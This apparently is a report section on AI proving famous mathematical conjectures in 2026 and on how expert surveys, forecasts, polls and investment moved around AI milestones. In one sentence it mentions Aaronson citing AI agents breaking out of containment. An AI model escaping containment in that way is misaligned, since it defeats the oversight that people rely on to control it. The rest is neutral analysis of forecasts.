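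Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem for a year with the help of AI, and had obtained computer-checked proofs for related equations. *anaguma's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, relays Buckmaster's worry that OpenAI had trained its model on the sessions in which he and Alpöge used its coding tool. OpenAI gives a different account. If the model had been trained on their drafts, the proof would be weaker evidence of its ability.

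Buckmaster called the result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) took up the comparison and asked whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. The analogy describes the effect on mathematicians' professional pride well, but it fits mathematics itself less well, because a theorem usually raises new questions instead of ending the subject the way a win ends a game.

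On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger proof, which needs no outside force. They used a computer to construct an approximate solution that blows up, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. People had posed the problems and developed the theories around them, but they guided the individual proofs much less than Buckmaster and Alpöge had guided theirs.

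The blog Proofs and Prompts collected first reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), many of them from specialists in the fields concerned. Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Xiaolei Wu found that the model had solved almost all the major open problems in his field, about a year earlier than he had expected. Wu also noticed people claiming that the problems solved in their own fields had not been very important. That looks like the AI effect within hours of a result, although Wu doesn't say what those people had thought of the problems before.

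Henry Wilton was angry. He called open problems a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, and objected that OpenAI had not said how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. That information matters to anyone judging what the model can do, because 372 successes give a different impression when listed with some 3,600 failures.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts as the sum

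ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, numbers with a real and an imaginary part. Leaving aside some zeros that mathematicians understand well, the hypothesis says that every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of exactly 1/2.

The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let N(x) be the number of primes up to x, and L(x) a standard smooth estimate of it. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the error is limited:

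|N(x) − L(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π

For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is within about 1.1 million of that number. The actual error is about 38,000. Without the hypothesis, nobody could rule out much larger errors for some huge x.

OpenAI's October manuscripts had included a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states only that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already worked through that proof, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

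Alpöge's timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to a finished proof on 16 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. He says he proposed combining two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Alpöge works for Anthropic, which had an interest in giving Claude credit, but he was also giving up some of his own credit for the most famous proof of his career.

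At least one person, Alessandro Maria Masullo, was working towards a proof without AI. He had a draft of about 940 pages, which by his own account was far from ready. If it turns out to work, people could have solved the problem without AI, and the AI proof would be stronger evidence of great speed than of a kind of reasoning that people lack.

### How a computer settles whether a proof is right

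Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. In an ordinary proof, an author might write "clearly n is even" and expect the reader to fill in the reason, but in Lean every step has to follow, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions or results already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the steps, and whether or not anybody understands them.

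This leaves two main ways to go wrong. The code may prove something other than the theorem people care about, for instance because of a faulty definition, or the checking software may have a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and described four checks:

- Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
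- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written kernels accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Sutherland, who had not wanted to meet an AI that could do this, ran many of the checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but this matters little because other people repeated them and the kernels do not rely on any AI.

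Checking that a formal statement matches the informal one still depends on people. When Anthropic released a proof of another famous conjecture on 23 November, that the algebraic complexity classes VP and VNP differ, it acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had made this check. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports this, and adds that the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as open.

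Some of the public didn't believe the proof. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes a supposed debunking that many people shared. Alpöge had added to the doubt by saying that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted the figure was a joke and the real length was 60,000 pages. Luke Sernau and others soon cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length.

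### Forecasts before and after the proof

Hardly anyone had expected a proof in 2026, even after the events of September and October:

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | a solution in the 2040s |
| Superforecasters | after Navier–Stokes | 10% chance of another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 |
| Tao | October 2026 | an AI-assisted proof around 2050 |
| Metaculus | days before the proof | a solution in 2035 |

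Claude did no better. When someone asked it for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it gave 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz points out that its biggest mistake was failing to consider why anyone would be asking.

The Metaculus dates probably exaggerate the surprise. The site combines people's standing forecasts, and many people never revise theirs. If 60 of 100 forecasters chose 2045 two years ago and never updated, the median is still 2045 even if the other 40 now say 2030. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The shift from the 2040s to 2035 could also partly reflect earlier forecasters returning to update their answers. Mowshowitz guesses that the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026. Tao's date was one person's forecast, given only a month before the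 proof, so slow updating cannot explain it.

Prediction markets have the opposite weakness, since traders can react within minutes and may go too far. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Before the Riemann proof, traders put the chance of someone settling it before 2028 at 5%. Within about a week they put it above 50%. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. The jump was also a response to the proofs about VP and VNP, algebraic relatives of P and NP, which came out that same week.

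### Who changed their mind

Yudkowsky had expected dangerous AI all along, so the proof confirmed his view more than it changed it. He compared it to a private company announcing "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium", which is not yet weapons-grade. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including making better AI. He also thought this result was harder to dismiss than earlier ones because people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis beforehand. Sceptics could say of the earlier results that AI had solved famous problems that happened to be easy for it, as it may have done in October.

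The point about selection is fair, but it is weaker because there are few dated warnings. AI companies could also choose among several famous problems, and the public hears mainly about the ones they solve.

When Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Aaronson jokingly put human-like AI 4,000 years away. A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right, and he himself wrong, about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. He remembered sceptical computer scientists saying twenty years earlier that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium problems, and he accused those who now discounted such results of a "shell game". He also gave AlphaGo, language models and AI agents breaking out of containment as reasons for changing his mind.

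The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Now he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. He wrote this a week before the Riemann announcement, so he was responding to earlier results. VentureBeat reports that on 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, brought forward the forecast for general AI he had held for nearly two decades. The timing suggests a connection with the proof but doesn't establish one.

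Young mathematicians had begun to worry about their careers before the largest results arrived. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, so the survey missed the reaction to the October manuscripts and the Riemann proof. Expecting to lose a job in mathematics also doesn't require believing that general AI is near.

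### Easy to check

The main argument against drawing wider conclusions is that mathematics, like Go, gives an AI unusually clear feedback, because a checker such as Lean can verify which of its attempted proofs are correct. Williams suggests that AI may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the same fact, so the disagreement is about AI research. If that research is mostly tasks with clear scores, such as making a program run faster or a model learn from less data, then skill at checkable problems could speed up AI development. If it depends more on judging which questions are worth asking, the proof is weaker evidence that AI could do this. Häggström takes the first view and considers AI research quite similar to mathematics.

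Another reply is that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, accepted this but answered that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might then be "easier than expected" too. His point makes this explanation less reassuring, but it isn't separate evidence that such algorithms are close.

### Theorems and understanding

Many mathematicians said a proof nobody understands misses the purpose of mathematics. Maksym Radziwiłł said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the Lean proof "doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) collects these reactions and some warmer ones. James Maynard, for example, thought the proof could rank among the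 pinnacles of mathematics once people understand it.

David Bessis had made this argument in April 2026, before any of that year's famous results, which suggests that it wasn't just the AI effect, with mathematicians deciding that theorems don't matter as soon as machines became good at proving them. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician William Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis gives the example of a theorem of his own that was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. Finding the definitions was the hard part, and other mathematicians later used them in a 700-page book. He also says that the profession gives its best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems and gives no credit for definitions. By that account, mathematicians had long valued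 understanding in principle while rewarding difficult proofs, and AI has made that inconsistency more harmful.

Tao (2026) raised a practical version of the worry on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that the Navier–Stokes question had little direct use in areas such as weather forecasting, and mattered mainly because working on it could lead to new mathematics. A solution produced mostly by AI might answer the question but spoil it as a source of further advances.

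Tao had said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis because proving it would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked the three November results by how well mathematicians understood them and put the Riemann proof last. A very early look suggested that the proof drew on the full power of modern number theory. Whether people find the new ideas he had hoped for will depend on what they can extract from the code.

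### The stock market

Financial markets seem to have reacted very little to the proof. Mowshowitz headed his passage on the subject "The Market Does Not Care", though no study seems to have separated the proof's effect on share prices from that of other news that week. The proof has almost no direct commercial value, since mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Investors may have thought it irrelevant to profits, or share prices may already have reflected AI progress on this scale. Either could explain flat prices, so they are weak evidence of whether investors think general AI is near.

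## Forecasts, funding and public opinion over the whole period

Each case so far follows one milestone, and much of its evidence comes from people who happened to comment at the time. Surveys, forecasting tournaments, opinion polls and investment figures cover more people over longer periods. They can show whether beliefs changed around a milestone or were changing anyway, though no series runs unbroken from the 1950s to now.

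### Expert surveys since 1972

The oldest poll by far is Donald Michie's 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. He asked how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence "at adult human level" and offered five answers, from 5 years to more than 50. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint the results as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. One person chose 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost every later survey had given a shorter wait, despite early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism.

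In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI researchers.

The longest series of forecasts with constant wording began in 2016, when the survey in which Grace and colleagues asked about Go also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers for 2023, when the survey went to researchers from six venues instead of two. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that used a definition that was easier to meet. The newest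 dates come from a standing panel of AI experts, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

| Year | Who answered | Response rate | What machines must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | unknown | show intelligence at adult human level | 2022 |
| 2006 | 123 people at a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary | unknown | simulate every aspect of human intelligence | after 2056 |
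| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 researchers | 21% | do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 researchers | 20% | do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | 17% | same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 15% | same as 2016 | 2047 |
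| 2026 | panel of AI experts | invited panel | beat 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

The median in the last column moved from 2040 to 2061 between the polls before and after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, more likely because the polls put different questions to different people than because AlphaGo made experts more sceptical. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from the list of most cited researchers, while 72 came from the conferences on general AI, the group keenest to reply. The median for the most cited researchers alone was 2050. Grace and colleagues also deliberately used a harder definition, and warned that surveys with easier ones should produce earlier dates.

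The 2016 and 2022 results are much easier to compare because the wording stayed the same. The median moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. In those six years DeepMind released AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2, and OpenAI released GPT-3. If any of these convinced a large share of researchers that general AI was much closer, something else must have roughly offset the effect on the median.

The 2026 date is a conditional forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that general AI existed, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it did, and the median answer was 2050. Together, these answers imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The panel put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so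 that year is roughly 2057. The panellists also have to forecast what other panellists will agree to, so anyone who expects the AI effect to delay agreement should give a later date.

### Asking the same people twice

Forecast dates may differ between two surveys because different people replied. To address this, Zhang and colleagues wrote again in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers. They believed they were the first to ask the same people for a second forecast of AI progress.

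The median date given by these 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076. Zhang and colleagues note that a fourteen-year shift could easily be chance with so few people and such widely scattered answers. But it doesn't support the idea that three more years of successes had led researchers to forecast earlier dates.

The newly contacted researchers were more optimistic than the 2016 group about particular tasks. They gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the 2019 question was harder because it required that somebody had done the task in public, not just that it was possible. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for doing well in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. The date for general machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant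 correlation between people's dates for milestones and their dates for HLMI. This is a weak test because each person dated only three milestones, but it suggests that many researchers didn't see the tasks as steps towards general AI.

The forecasts for single tasks were not all too slow, either. The 2016 group had given a 50% chance that a machine would master a standard set of Atari games by late 2033, and DeepMind published a system that did so in March 2020. But overall the group had expected machines to reach about four milestones by the start of 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two, though they added that several others might already have been feasible.

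### Thirteen years in one year

The drop from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is the only large change in the series. The method the researchers use to calculate this date also makes it very sensitive.

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 60. The researchers fit a smooth curve through each person's points, average all the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year may not match anyone's opinion. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and half gave it 10%, the average would be 50% by 2047. Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The curves also rise slowly, so a modest change in probability can shift the date by many years. In 2022 the average forecast was 10% by 2029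 and 50% by 2060. A straight line between those points gives 33% by 2047, and a year later the figure for 2047 was 50%. This rise from roughly a third to a half is a real change of mind, but a less dramatic one than the thirteen-year shift from 2060 to 2047 suggests.

The forecast date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. Forecasts for 32 individual tasks moved earlier by one year on average, although 11 of the 32 moved later. The big changes were in the broadest questions.

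Wording affects forecasts even more than the year of the survey does. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. In 2023 the answers were 2047 and 2116, although an occupation is presumably made of tasks. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that people who first think about surgeons and truck drivers may become more cautious, but they do not know which is right. The form of the question also matters, since people asked to name the year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

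These gaps are a good reason to distrust any particular date, but a weaker reason to distrust the change between surveys. Grace and colleagues used the same mixture of wordings in both years, and even the wording that produced later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined figure for 2022. The answers about occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Adding four publication venues doesn't seem to have made much difference.

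A low response rate could still distort the results. The organisers say in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that their invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to give earlier dates, so a fully representative sample might have produced a date somewhat before 2047.

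Researchers answered one survey between June and August 2022 and the next in autumn 2023. Between the two, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the two open letters appeared, and AI dominated technology news. Language models probably caused most of the change, given how little the forecast date had moved before. But the surveys can't show whether researchers were responding to the models' exam scores, to conversations with chatbots, or to hearing Geoffrey Hinton say he was worried.

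### The tournament of 2022 and the panel that followed

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which was more demanding than a survey because participants had to defend their answers. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and debating their forecasts in teams. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that general AI existed. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, while experts put it at 3% and 45.5%. Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered this question, and five of the experts specialised in AI.

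The participants also disagreed about the danger from AI. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave it 3%, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The participants last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so the tournament is a fairly good record of what careful forecasters believed a month before ChatGPT came out.

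By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected general AI later than experts did. On the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, superforecasters gave an 80% chance of general AI before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it happened. That implies about a 40% chance by 2047, roughly twice what the tournament's superforecasters had given for 2050. Their median was also three years earlier than the experts'. The definitions differ and the groups may not include the same people, so the exact numbers aren't comparable, but different wording would not easily explain why superforecasters went from later dates than experts to earlier ones.

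The panel is better evidence of how individuals' beliefs changed because the same people answer more than once. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose least, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

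These changes are small for a nine-month period that included the first gold-medal scores by AI systems at the Mathematical Olympiad. The second round closed on 11 May 2026, before any of that year's famous results in mathematics, so any effect of the Riemann proof on the panel can appear only in a later round.

### Who was too slow

On 24 October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader says "in six months", it should be read as six to eighteen months.

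The table combines some of his examples with the Forecasting Research Institute's:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem | about 2054 (researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
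| Best score on a hard programming benchmark | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The researchers' forecast for mathematics was off by about 28 years, even though they made it less than two years before the event. The error had not shrunk as the event approached, since the same kind of question in the 2023 survey had produced an estimate of about 2050. Experts also disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter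 put it at 30% or less. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who did expect it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

On the programming benchmark, the experts had not expected 33% until the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The score came from a particular set of questions, and the benchmark's questions change, but that does not explain a gap of several years.

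Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often made forecasts midway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points, but low scores tend to multiply. After a rise from 2% to 4%, for example, the next step of the same size is to 8%, not 6%. This rule fails near the top of the scale, where scores have no room to double, but most of the forecasts were for benchmarks where scores were still low.

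Todd's early scoring will find more underestimates than overestimates, even among unbiased forecasters. In October, a forecast for the end of December can already be proven too low, if the result has passed it, but it can't yet be proven too high. This bias can't explain errors as large as those in mathematics, but it is a reason not to draw conclusions from the number of smaller misses. Todd also chose the questions himself, and he says his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may prove too high.

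Forecasters were much more accurate about the economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now. People who had expected both benchmarks and the economy to change slowly were right only about the economy, so they could reasonably conclude that benchmarks matter less than they had thought.

### What forecasters did after being wrong

Todd says that he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI the most, also revised their forecasts the most between the panel's two rounds. This is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the individuals who missed by the most were the ones who changed.

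Some of the most aggressive forecasters also brought their dates forward. *AI 2027* was a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and progress then becomes explosive. Todd reports that the forecasters who wrote it estimated events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They were responding to an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rather than to a milestone. METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI.

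Others still expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, had argued that general AI was several decades away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. His forecast seems to have moved closer, but it is still much later than Lifland's.

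Accuracy on near-term questions does little to settle who is right about when general AI will arrive. Epoch AI compared people's forecasts for 2025 with the results and found that those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not significant. The two groups mostly agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what follows from them. Someone who never thought their date for general AI depended on a benchmark can be wrong about the benchmark and keep the date without being stubborn.

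Estimates of AI's danger have changed even less than forecasts of when it will reach human level. In Michie's 1972 poll, about half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. The figure was 2% in 2019. In 2023 it was 5% again on most versions of the question, even though the expected date of HLMI moved thirteen years closer that year.

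Part of the reason may be that people say 5% when they mean "unlikely but not impossible". AI Impacts found that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when it asked for a percentage, and about 750,000 times smaller when it asked for odds of one in some number. A measure this crude could miss a real change in how worried people are.

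Researchers' views on what to do about the risk may have changed more. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found disagreement about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different researchers different questions. That July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories volunteered, so they aren't a representative sample of their colleagues. Still, a request like this from inside the companies would have been very surprising in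 2016.

### Newspapers and opinion polls

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) provides the best long record of what the public was reading about AI. Fast and Horvitz collected paragraphs about AI published in The New York Times between 1986 and 2016, and paid people to rate how optimistic each one was and mark specific hopes and fears. Discussion of AI increased sharply from 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the thirty years. Worries about losing control of AI, ethics and jobs grew in the later years, as did hopes for medicine and education.

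The increase therefore began twelve years after Deep Blue's victory and two years before Watson's. Watson and AlphaGo may have added to it but can't have started it. The study covers only one newspaper and ends in June 2016, three months after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. It also measures what journalists wrote, which may differ from what readers believed.

The most useful series on beliefs comes from the Pew Research Center. Since 2021 it has asked Americans the same question, whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

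| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

Almost all of the change took place in the first seven or eight months of 2023, so the public and the researchers seem to have shifted at about the same time. Pew's December 2022 poll, taken two weeks after ChatGPT's release, found almost no change from the year before, so the release alone did not alarm people. They became more concerned over the following months, as they used the chatbot, heard about GPT-4 and read about the open letters. The figures barely changed over the next two years, even though AI test scores kept rising and OpenAI made a breakthrough on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. This may be because Pew asks about AI in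 daily life, where few people encounter such puzzles.

In Gallup's polls with Bentley University, by contrast, the share of Americans who said that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. The two results do not conflict, because a person can be uneasy about where AI is going and also find that it has done them little harm. But respectable polls can be cited to support either the claim that public fear is growing or the claim that it is declining.

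The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey measures beliefs closer to the old question of whether machines think. In 2023 one in five American adults believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Opposition to building such systems had grown since the first round in 2021. No comparable poll exists for Deep Blue or Watson.

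By autumn 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", while 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to an Associated Press–NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The report came out a month after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement and six weeks before the Riemann proof. The two members of the public it quoted at most length were a teacher angry about the lack of regulation and a truck driver afraid of self-driving trucks.

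The public also expects less from AI than the people who build it do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, their own employer. Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. In addition, 5% of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with over half of the staff. Anthropic's employees see new models early, but they also chose to work there, so the gap doesn't show which group is right. It suggests that much of the public's concern has little to do with expecting general AI soon.

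### Investment since 2013

Stanford University's AI Index has published yearly totals for worldwide corporate investment in AI, including private funding, acquisitions and share offerings. The figures below all come from its 2024 edition because later editions revise the totals for earlier years.

| Year | Billions of dollars | Change | Milestones that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 15 | | |
| 2014 | 19 | +31% | |
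| 2015 | 25 | +34% | |
| 2016 | 34 | +33% | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 2017 | 54 | +59% | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero |
| 2018 | 80 | +48% | |
| 2019 | 103 | +30% | |
| 2020 | 147 | +42% | GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 |
| 2021 | 337 | +130% | |
| 2022 | 235 | −30% | ChatGPT, on 30 November |
| 2023 | 189 | −19% | GPT-4 and the bar exam |

This table can support very different accounts of investment, depending on the starting year. The 59% rise in the year after AlphaGo's victory may partly be a response to it, but investment was already growing by about a third a year before the match and in the year of the match. The biggest increase followed AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3, in a year when very low interest rates were pushing money into technology companies of every kind. Investment then fell in the two years when language models became famous and researchers changed their forecasts most. The total does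 not show the surge of money into generative AI in 2023, because other kinds of AI lost funding. The next edition of the index put investment in 2024 at $252 billion, up by about a quarter on its revised figure for 2023. The series starts too late to cover Deep Blue or Watson.

### Why timing is not enough

A milestone followed by more investment or earlier forecasts may not have caused either. An existing trend may have continued, as it did for investment in 2016, or cheaper computing power may have produced both the milestone and the optimism. Investment may also have led to the milestone. Google bought DeepMind two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and earlier investment paid for the 1,202 processors that ran the program. Milestones now come so close together that annual surveys cannot separate their effects. A change in expert opinion between the summers of 2026 and 2027 could reflect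 results on the Navier–Stokes equations, the Riemann hypothesis, or anything that happens in spring 2027.

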